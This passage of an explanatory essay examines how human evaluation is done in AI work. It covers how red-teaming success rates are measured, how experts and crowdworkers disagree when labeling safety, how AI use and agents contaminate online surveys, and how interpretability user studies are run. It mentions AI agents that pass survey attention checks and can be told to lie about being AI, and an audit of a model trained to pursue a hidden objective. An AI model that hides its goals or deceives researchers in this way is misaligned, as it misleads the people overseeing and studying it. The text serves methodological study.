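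The second condition can fail because of the requests themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from another study, which had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Part of the reported success therefore came from models answering acceptable questions.

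It can also fail because the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose the judge catches a share t of the truly harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is a, the judge will on average report:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose two models each produce harmful replies 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of them for both. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the first model's harmless replies and 5% of the second's, the measured harm rates will be about 1.9% and 5.9%. The second model will look about three times as dangerous as the first, although they are equally safe. False alarms distort the results most when harm is rare, because nearly all the replies are harmless.

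Researchers can correct for this by having people label a random sample of each model's replies, estimating t and f separately for each model, and solving the equation for a:

a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the second model, that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. The correction needs a good estimate of f. If the people who checked the sample had estimated f at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would have been 2.2%. They also have to agree on what counts as harm, since the formula treats their labels as correct.

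### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Not every red-teaming exercise has to be a controlled experiment. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, many exercises aim to show that a failure exists, and a serious failure matters regardless of who finds it.

When the goal of red-teaming is to find serious failures, a few prolific and skilled attackers are an asset, and varied instructions are better than standardised ones. Once someone has found a serious failure, psychology's lessons about statistical power and representative samples matter little, but its lessons about measurement still apply. Someone with the right knowledge has to confirm that the output is dangerous, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that their crowdworkers could do this for questions about explosives or drugs. It also helps to know whether the failure appears on every try or once in a thousand.

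The lesson about narrow samples applies when a search finds nothing. None of the 38,961 attempts in the Anthropic exercise was a request for harmful code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the data. People with different backgrounds might have found these attacks, even if more attempts of the same kind would not have revealed them.

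Researchers need to follow much more of psychologists' advice when they estimate an attack success rate or compare two models. They have to decide which attackers and requests the rate is meant to represent, recruit enough people, and fix the number of tries and the definition of success in advance. They should assign people to models at random, or have everyone attack every model, and treat each person as the unit of analysis when they calculate uncertainty. Giving each attempt a specific rule to target, as STAR did, helps spread effort across different harms.

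Even then, an absolute rate is hard to interpret. Researchers can't draw a random sample of future attackers, and attackers will change their approach as models change. A statement like "12% of attacks succeed" therefore describes one group of people under one set of conditions. A comparison of two models under the same conditions is easier to defend, though a different group of attackers could still reverse the result.

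Developers can overestimate an improvement when they measure it with attacks collected for discovery. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply. About 100 will succeed, and the developer saves those to test a fix. Even if the fix does nothing, only about ten of the 100 will succeed the second time, so the fix will seem to have stopped 90% of attacks. This is regression to the mean again. Rerunning the saved requests on both the old and new models would reveal the mistake.

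## When experts and crowds disagree

Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowdworkers could recognise dangerous advice about explosives or drugs, and hiring a chemist might have helped. But experts and crowds disagree for several reasons, and only some of those reasons make the expert's label better.

### Knowledge, attention and values

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they take a blood thinner and asks which painkiller to use, and it recommends ibuprofen. A pharmacist marks the reply as unsafe because the combination can cause serious bleeding, but most crowdworkers mark it as safe. The crowdworkers may not know about the interaction, or they may have skimmed past the words "blood thinner".

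Suppose the chatbot also explains the risk and leaves the choice to the user. The pharmacist may still object, while a crowdworker who understands the danger equally well may think adults should decide for themselves. More knowledge or closer reading would not settle that disagreement, because the two hold different values.

Each explanation predicts something different. If crowdworkers lack knowledge, telling them about the interaction should change their labels. If they read carelessly, paying them to read carefully or removing the fastest raters should bring the crowd's labels closer to the pharmacist's. If the two groups hold different values, the gap should remain even when everyone knows the facts and has read the reply. Most people should also give the same answer when asked again.

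Researchers also need to make sure both groups are answering the same question. An expert who applies a company's safety policy and a crowdworker who reports personal offence can give different labels without disagreeing.

### What experts notice that crowds miss

Machine translation offers a fairly clean comparison of experts and crowds. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators and crowdworkers to score the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. For Chinese to English, they used ten translations of each of 155 news documents, two by people and eight by machines. The professionals ranked the two human versions highest, while the crowdworkers ranked a machine version first and one of the human versions seventh.

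The crowd's ten averages all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so part of the crowd's ranking was probably due to chance. But the English-to-German results suggest that crowdworkers also had different tastes from the professionals. The professionals ranked a deliberately free paraphrase by linguists third, behind two other human translations, while the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because such translations are easier to check.

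Another six professionals marked up to five errors per passage and rated how serious each one was. The human translations again scored best in both languages. Anyone who knows both languages can check a marked error, so the crowdworkers' lack of knowledge is a more convincing explanation for the disagreement than a difference in taste. Still, only one crowdworker scored each passage, compared with three professionals. Carelessness would also have brought the crowd's average scores closer together, and the paper does not report how long the crowdworkers spent reading.

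Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, did look at reading time. They collected ratings of 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often wandered off the subject. Three English teachers rated all 400 stories. The other raters were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, with different workers in each experiment. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The ranges come from three repeats of the human-story task on different days.

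| Raters | Coherence: human / GPT-2 | Relevance: human / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, separately | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers, separately | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

Crowdworkers who saw only one kind of story rated human stories and GPT-2's about the same. When they saw both kinds together, the gap between their scores for the two grew to between 60% and 70% of the teachers' gap. Evidently they could tell the difference, but needed both kinds to compare. The teachers had a comparison because they rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

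Inattention also affected the crowdworkers' ratings. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions. When Karpinska and colleagues removed such workers from one day's data, the average coherence rating of the human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, but the relevance rating hardly changed. Much of the teachers' apparent expertise in this study may therefore come from practice and careful reading.

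The teachers' preference for human stories was at least repeatable. Three more teachers, hired through a freelance platform, also preferred the human stories. So did the teachers in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), which used the same set-up.

These systems are old, and raters' knowledge probably matters more now. In a pilot for *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), crowdworkers explained their judgements by pointing to grammar and spelling, while experts pointed to repetition, factual errors and violations of common sense. Current chatbots rarely make spelling mistakes, and they write fluently even when they give dangerous medical advice, so a rater who relies on the quality of the writing will miss the danger.

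### Careless participants and borrowed answers

Psychologists learned to distrust online data before chatbots were widely used. In a 2020 paper, Michael Chmielewski and Sarah Kucker compared MTurk data from before, during and after the summer of 2018. That summer, more participants failed checks on the validity of their answers, a widely used personality test became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening out people who failed the checks reduced these problems. A researcher who skipped the screening could have wrongly concluded that the original findings were false.

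Margaret Webb and June Tangney reported in 2022 that at most 14 of their 529 MTurk participants had supplied valid data. Critics replied that the pair had analysed raw data without the basic checks that other platforms build in. One critic, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, thinks 5% to 10% of data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform.

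Language models made bad answers harder to spot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 MTurk workers in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones, and it classified between 33% and 46% of the workers' 46 summaries as written by a language model, depending on how strict they made it. They chose the task because it was tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the rate for other tasks may have been lower.

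*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform designed for researchers, in July and August 2025. The researchers suspected participants of using a language model if they admitted it, pasted text into every open-ended question, or copied the survey's text and pasted in something from elsewhere. That included 41 of 49 people on MTurk (84%) and 4 of 50 on Prolific (8%). The Prolific sample is small, so its result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 19%, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions on either platform.

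An AI agent that completes the whole survey by itself is a different problem. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. This proves that such fraud is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon and colleagues looked for agents among 5,200 respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that they flagged about 16% of the 400 responses from MTurk and fewer than 1% of the roughly 4,800 from elsewhere. The flagged answers were worse than answers the researchers got from real chatbots, so Gordon suspects that most came from old-fashioned scripts.

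Gordon works for Prolific, which paid for the study and created the detection tool. In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify this because Prolific has not released the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who include Gordon and a former adviser to Prolific, argue that Westwood conflates separate risks and overstates the danger. Both sides could be right, since few AI agents may be taking surveys now even though little would stop them. Gordon is not confident about predicting even the next couple of months.

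### Which checks still work

Researchers used to catch careless participants by looking for people who finished too fast. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected users of language models were slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. A multiple-choice question about the text participants had just read worked better. Only 67% of the suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Any current chatbot could have answered it, so the suspected users had probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves and used the chatbot only for writing.

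Records of typing and pasting were the most useful evidence. Xu and Malkin also asked, "What's the shape of a red ball?" Suspected users mostly called it a sphere, while other people mostly called it round or a circle. Many people would honestly answer "sphere", so a researcher can't exclude someone for that answer alone, but a sudden increase in "sphere" answers would suggest a problem with the sample.

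Attempts to prevent participants from using AI had mixed results. When researchers asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, none seemed to use it, compared with 4 of 50 who were not asked, but this difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced apparent AI use, but 29% of the participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

Different checks work against agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants but 17% of AI agents passed an attention check based on a video. Xu and Malkin found that ordinary commercial agents often identified themselves as AI when asked, though a fraudster could instruct an agent to lie.

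False alarms are also a risk. One team suspected bots in its own Prolific data but later accepted, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that the patterns it had relied on were not enough to establish that bots were present.

Most of these checks need written answers, but a preference label is a single click, so a rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better leaves no pasted text to find. Suppose 8% of raters do this, the chatbot always picks model B's reply, and the other raters are evenly split. B will then win 54% of the comparisons. If 84% of raters do it, B will win 92%.

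Agreement coefficients would not reveal the problem and might even improve. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers resembled one another more than human answers did. Raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, and a developer could mistake their agreement for high-quality labelling. Developers could ask raters to explain a random sample of their choices, which would at least restore the evidence from typing and pasting. They could also have popular chatbots judge the same pairs, and investigate raters whose choices match a chatbot's implausibly often.

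Some researchers handle crowdworkers' use of language models poorly even when they notice it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing some that came from language models, and about one in seven of those 44 had kept them without any special treatment.

### When both groups may be right

Attentive raters who know the facts can still disagree with experts. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, studied 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. On average, five professional raters with training in safety policy judged each image, along with 32 people recruited in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The paper reports that for 25% of the images,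 a majority of the experts considered the image safe while the diverse raters considered it unsafe.

The two groups used different scales. The experts chose "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". The other group scored each image from 0 to 4 twice, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it. To compare the groups, Rastogi and colleagues took the larger of each person's two scores, then the most common result for each image, and tried different cut-offs for "unsafe". They do not say which cut-off produced the 25%.

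Suppose the larger scores for one image are as follows:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 12 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The most common score is 0, so the image counts as safe, although 20 of the 32 people saw some harm in it. It would count as unsafe if the test were whether most people gave at least 1, but safe if the cut-off were 2. Using the larger of each person's scores for harm to themselves and harm to others makes an image more likely to count as unsafe, because someone who sees no harm but thinks others might be offended counts as having seen harm. All ten demographic groups gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves.

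The choice of images also affected the gap. All of them came from a public contest in which people submitted examples of unsafe output, and at least three of five experts had judged 53% of the contest's images unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which the experts had disagreed with one another or with the submitter. In their final set, at least three experts had judged only 24% of the images unsafe. The diverse raters could therefore be stricter than the experts on about three times as many images as they could be more lenient on.

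In the DICES conversations, the gap was reversed, and the expert was much more likely than the crowd to choose "unsafe". Rastogi and colleagues suggest that images may be more open to interpretation than text. The selection of images could also explain some of the reversal.

The gap was largest for images involving bias, which the diverse raters often considered unsafe when the experts did not. One rater objected to a sexualised picture with the comment, "A secretary does not have to be a woman." The experts very likely knew of this stereotype, but they may have cared about it less or followed a policy that allowed it. Researchers could test these explanations by asking the experts how harmful they personally find the images and asking the other raters to apply the policy.

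Demographic diversity seems to explain little of the gap. A randomly chosen woman would give a higher score than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time, and a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater 57% of the time. Women agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with men. The experts' backgrounds are unknown, so the study can't show whether a more diverse group of experts would have come closer to the public's view.

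### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined whether experts agree with one another, as developers often hope they will. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then worked separately. They scored each reply on eight qualities from 1 to 5, where 5 was best, so a 5 for severity of harm meant no foreseeable harm.

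| Quality | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The other three qualities had ICCs within the same range (an ICC measures agreement between individual raters, where 1 is perfect). By the Spearman-Brown formula, a developer would need to average scores from about eight such psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75 for active listening, and from about 32 to reach it for boundaries.

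The low ICCs for harm may exaggerate the disagreement. The average ratings were around 4 or higher, which suggests that the psychiatrists considered most replies fairly safe. When replies differ little in safety, small disagreements between raters make up most of the variation and the ICC falls, much as kappa falls when harm is rare.

According to the abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but the detailed results show slightly more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. A rating typically differed from the three psychiatrists' average by 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers report a p-value of 0.022 for the difference between suicide and ADHD. If they chose that comparison after seeing the results for all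 ten kinds of risk, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, the psychiatrists clearly disagreed no less where mistakes could be fatal.

### Whether the disagreement is principled

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different but coherent clinical philosophies. In interviews after the rating, psychiatrist A described putting safety first, B wanted replies that would encourage people to seek help, and C stressed cultural context and clear statements of a chatbot's limits. On this view, averaging their scores produces a compromise none of them would endorse, and more training would only pressure them to conform.

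The scores for boundaries seem to support this argument, since C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In the interview, C said that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be providing therapy.

But the written scale required "a clear role statement" for a 4, so C may simply have followed the instructions more literally. The description of a 2 also combined two faults, giving no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a reply that had no disclaimer but sensibly recommended a doctor did not fit any level. Asking about disclaimers and overstepping separately might have removed much of the disagreement without anyone changing their philosophy.

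The statistics show less conflict than the researchers suggest. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which they interpret as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. A constant difference in strictness would also make alpha negative. If two raters give every reply a 4 and the third gives every reply a 2, two-thirds of the pairs of ratings for each reply differ, compared with about 44% of pairs drawn at random from all the ratings. Alpha is then about −0.5, even though no rater's scores change from one reply to the next.

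The researchers also appear to have misread the direction of the harm scales. They describe C as the rater who saw the most potential harm, but on the published scale C's scores of 4.73 and 4.78 indicate the least harm. C could consistently believe that the replies were safe but failed to state their limits, which is a different philosophy from the one the paper describes.

Interviews cannot settle the matter either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often explain their own behaviour with plausible theories instead of its actual causes. A psychiatrist who has just rated 360 replies can probably give thoughtful reasons for the scores, whether or not those reasons produced them.

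With only three raters, it is also impossible to distinguish a clinical philosophy from a personal habit of scoring high or low. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so it is unknown how often they would have contradicted their own scores. Karpinska and colleagues tested this by having two of their English teachers rescore 60 stories on which they had strongly disagreed. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier score. After discussing the remaining differences, they reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. Psychiatrists may disagree more deeply than English teachers, but this result suggests that some of their differences could be lapses.

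The psychiatrists also saw only one message and one reply, without the user's age, history or circumstances. B pointed out that each rater had to imagine the user and might imagine someone different. Two psychiatrists could then disagree about the same reply because one pictured a frightened 15-year-old and the other a stable adult, even if they would agree about each of those users. Adding these details to half of the messages would show how much of the disagreement comes from missing context.

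Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof and say that other panels need to repeat it. In a stronger test, researchers would recruit perhaps ten psychiatrists from each of several schools of thought, record their philosophies before showing them any replies, and have them rate some replies twice. If the disagreement is principled, psychiatrists with the same philosophy should agree with one another more than with the other psychiatrists.

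The study shows that three qualified people can receive the same training and still produce very different labels. It leaves open how much of the difference a better scale would remove.

### Choosing raters and testing their labels

A developer who asks whether a reply is "safe" may be asking several questions that call for different judges. A pharmacist can judge whether ibuprofen is dangerous with a blood thinner. People like the users are better placed to judge whether users would notice and understand a warning, which a pharmacist may judge poorly because the warning seems obvious. People who have learned a written policy are better placed to judge whether a reply breaks it. When a reply insults a group, members of that group may notice things that others miss, as the STAR results for hate speech suggest.

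Deciding whether a known risk is acceptable is harder to delegate. Experts can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but their training does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should accept. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients and carers have relevant experience too. A developer can ask all of these people, publish how their answers differ, and take responsibility for the decision. Averaging the answers into a single "safety" score would hide that decision.

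When a question has a right answer, developers can test whether experts know it. They can plant errors in some replies, such as a wrong dose, and measure how many the experts catch and how many correct replies they wrongly flag. They can also compare experts' predictions with what happens later. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, far fewer novices succeeded than experts had predicted. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that clinicians' assessments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. A psychiatrist's estimate of how likely a reply is to cause harm could be just as uncertain.

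Treating untested expert labels as "ground truth" can make a judge that is better than the experts look worse. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are truly dangerous, and the experts catch 16 of them and flag nothing else. An AI judge that correctly flags all 20 would appear to raise four false alarms. A developer who adjusted the judge to match the experts would train it to miss the four dangerous replies they missed.

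## Interpretability studies with users

In interpretability user studies, researchers can ask people to predict what a model will do, then run the model to see whether they were right. These predictions are easier to check than experts' labels of whether a chatbot's reply is acceptably safe, because nobody can look up the correct label. Many studies instead ask people how much they liked the explanation.

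### What the studies measure

User studies of explanations measure several outcomes, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) sorted 97 papers by which of these they measured. The loan-application experiment in the introduction used forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output for a new input. Counterfactual simulation is a variant in which people see the model's decision on one input and predict what it would do if that input were edited.

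Other studies test whether explanations help people spot a model's errors or make better decisions, such as which loans to approve. The easiest method is to ask people whether an explanation is clear, helpful or satisfying.

A good result on one outcome does not guarantee a good result on another. A loan officer could make better decisions by copying an accurate model without reading its explanations. Someone who predicts a model's outputs perfectly may still miss its errors if they share its mistaken assumptions.

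### A forward-simulation experiment

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports one of the more careful early experiments, which used two small models. One classified film review excerpts as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The study tested five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the words or facts that most influenced a decision, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule, for example that the model usually classifies reviews containing "bittersweet" as positive. A prototype explanation shows a similar example, and a decision-boundary explanation shows small edits that would change the model's answer. A composite explanation combines the other four. Each kind was tested with two models, for a total of ten conditions.

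The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. After excluding three people and testing ten a second time with a different model and explanation, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests, or about four per condition, and 2,166 predictions. The forward-simulation test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's prediction.
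2. Without looking back at the examples, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The new inputs had no explanations, because some explanations give away the answer. LIME, for instance, displays the model's predicted probability.

Hase and Bansal also had to stop people from succeeding without understanding the model. The review model was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who judged every review correctly would have predicted its output equally often. The researchers therefore chose inputs so that the model was right on only half of them, which reduced the score for this strategy to 50%.

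Before seeing explanations, participants predicted correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for income. The table combines the forward and counterfactual tests and shows how many percentage points participants gained afterwards, with 95% margins of error.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
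| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME's gain on income was statistically significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same responses by type of test, prototype explanations also produced a significant gain in counterfactual simulation, of 9.5 points (p = 0.032). That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, 20 independent tests would produce at least two significant results about a quarter of the time. These comparisons overlap, so that figure is only approximate, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

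The study doesn't show that the other explanations were useless either. The composite's effect on reviews could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are wide.

Some researchers test users before and after showing them explanations of a model, then attribute any improvement to the explanations. But by the second test, participants have also studied the examples twice and answered the same questions twice, so practice alone could have raised their scores. A control group that repeated every step without explanations would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

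### What reviews of the field found

Most research on AI explanations includes no user study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had the researchers' search terms for human testing in the title or abstract, and 16 of those were off topic. The researchers read the other 237 and found that 128 (0.7% of the total) had tested explanations with people.

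The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but left out "user study", a common name for this kind of research. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies for *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Even 607 papers would be only about 3% of 18,254. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had tested explanations with users. The share depends on which papers are counted, but in every count a large majority have no such test.

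The studies that do involve people are often weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. Of these, 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power calculation. In 68% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and the review found no evidence that papers with broader conclusions had larger samples.

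The 68% comes from a strict standard that counted a paper if it contained even one broad sentence, however careful the researchers were elsewhere. A power calculation would not have fixed the problem, because a larger sample of students still includes only students. A second review by Peters and Carman, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, found that most of over 200 studies had sampled only Western populations, yet drew conclusions about people more generally.

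Pičulin and colleagues add that most user studies lack a baseline or a placebo explanation. A placebo might be random highlights presented as the model's. People may read a loan application more carefully when parts of it are highlighted, so their predictions could improve even if the highlights mean nothing. Comparing the real explanation with random highlights, rather than with no highlights, keeps researchers from attributing that improvement to the explanation.

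### A study that planned its precision

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems. Researchers often score explanations by how accurately they reflect a model's reasoning, and assume that a higher score means better understanding. Baer and colleagues tested that assumption on 200 people recruited through Prolific, and preregistered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis.

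Participants saw a wavy line and predicted whether an AI would label it Class A or Class B. There was no real AI, and the researchers had drawn each line at random and added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. A coloured heatmap showed which part of the line had supposedly determined the label, but participants still had to work out that peaks and valleys mattered. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

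Because the researchers had made up the rule, they knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like. One group saw fully correct heatmaps. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
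| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With heatmaps that covered 70% of the right region, people did barely better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. They were significantly less accurate than with heatmaps that covered 85% or 100%. Reducing coverage to 55% lowered accuracy only slightly further, and the results ruled out a drop of ten points, the smallest difference the researchers considered meaningful.

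The comparison between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive. The difference was 6.6 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues think the correctness of real explanation methods could differ by about as much as it did in this comparison, so a developer choosing between two such methods would still not know whether the more correct one helps people more.

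The researchers had planned for 50 people per group, expecting to measure each group's average to within five points. They assumed individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, but it was 24 in the group shown fully correct heatmaps. Some people in that group worked out the task and others never did; 23 scored at least 80%, while many of the rest stayed near chance. Detecting a true difference of 6.6 points with 80% power would have taken about 125 people per group.

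The group average of 69% therefore doesn't show how the improvement was distributed across people. Better heatmaps seem to have increased the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone slightly more accurate.

Every group saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading. A fifth group with no heatmap could have shown which.

### Feeling that one understands

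Satisfaction ratings often don't track understanding, so they can't reliably replace these tests. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its decision. The composite explanations were among the highest rated in both tasks, yet they barely changed accuracy on the income task. On the review task, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so ratings were at best a weak guide to accuracy.

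In the study by Baer and colleagues, 40% of people in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but almost none of them could name the rule. Averaged across the four groups, the correlations between satisfaction ratings and accuracy were at most 0.24. They ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, but most were close to zero in the other groups.

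Some of that fall was inevitable, because nearly everyone in the two lowest groups was close to guessing. Pure guessing on 20 questions would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual figures were around 13, so most of the differences between people's scores were luck, which no rating could have predicted. The 85% group provides better evidence because its scores varied much more, and its correlations were still mostly near zero.

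Explanations that language models write for their own answers may be especially likely to make users overconfident. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer variations on yes-or-no questions. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, a two-point gain could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth nevertheless write in the abstract that explanations "consistently improve" people's accuracy.

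Explanations helped AI judges far more than people on the same kind of task, by about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. Part of the difference may be that the AI judges could apparently decline to answer, while people had to guess. But on the questions people answered, an AI judge made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time. A developer who tested explanations only on AI judges could greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

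Asking more questions about satisfaction may not help. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 explanations on five qualities, including plausibility and level of detail. A single underlying score accounted for 74% of the variation, so people seem to have given much the same overall impression in all five ratings. The ratings were only weakly linked to the automated metrics that researchers use to score explanations. The study did not measure understanding, so it doesn't show whether the metrics predict it.

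### Who takes part

The people who would use interpretability tools for safety are mostly engineers and auditors, but participants in user studies are often students or crowdworkers. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Engineers may learn more than beginners from the same explanation because they know more about how models work, or less because they already know what it shows.

Even experienced people can misuse interpretability tools. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites a study that found widespread misuse among data scientists, and its own interviews with nine people suggest one reason. When participants wanted information that an explanation did not contain, they often invented it without noticing. For example, some saw a chart of how a prediction changes with one fact about an applicant and took it as evidence of how important that fact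 was. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake.

Lay participants are the right choice for some questions. Xuan and colleagues were interested in people who want to know why an AI made a decision about their credit, and lay participants are a reasonable sample of that group. But they are a poor substitute for an auditor who spends weeks searching one model for a hidden flaw, since participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment typically finished in 12 minutes.

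In a more realistic test, researchers would plant flaws in a model and ask auditors to find them with and without the tool. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Because there were only four teams and they also used other techniques, it is hard to tell how much the interpretability tools contributed. But the exercise shows that researchers can run this kind of test with people who resemble real auditors.

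### Hand-picked examples

Much of the newest interpretability research tries to explain individual features inside a model. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. Researchers then describe each feature in words, often by looking at the texts that activate it most, and publish a few of the clearest examples.

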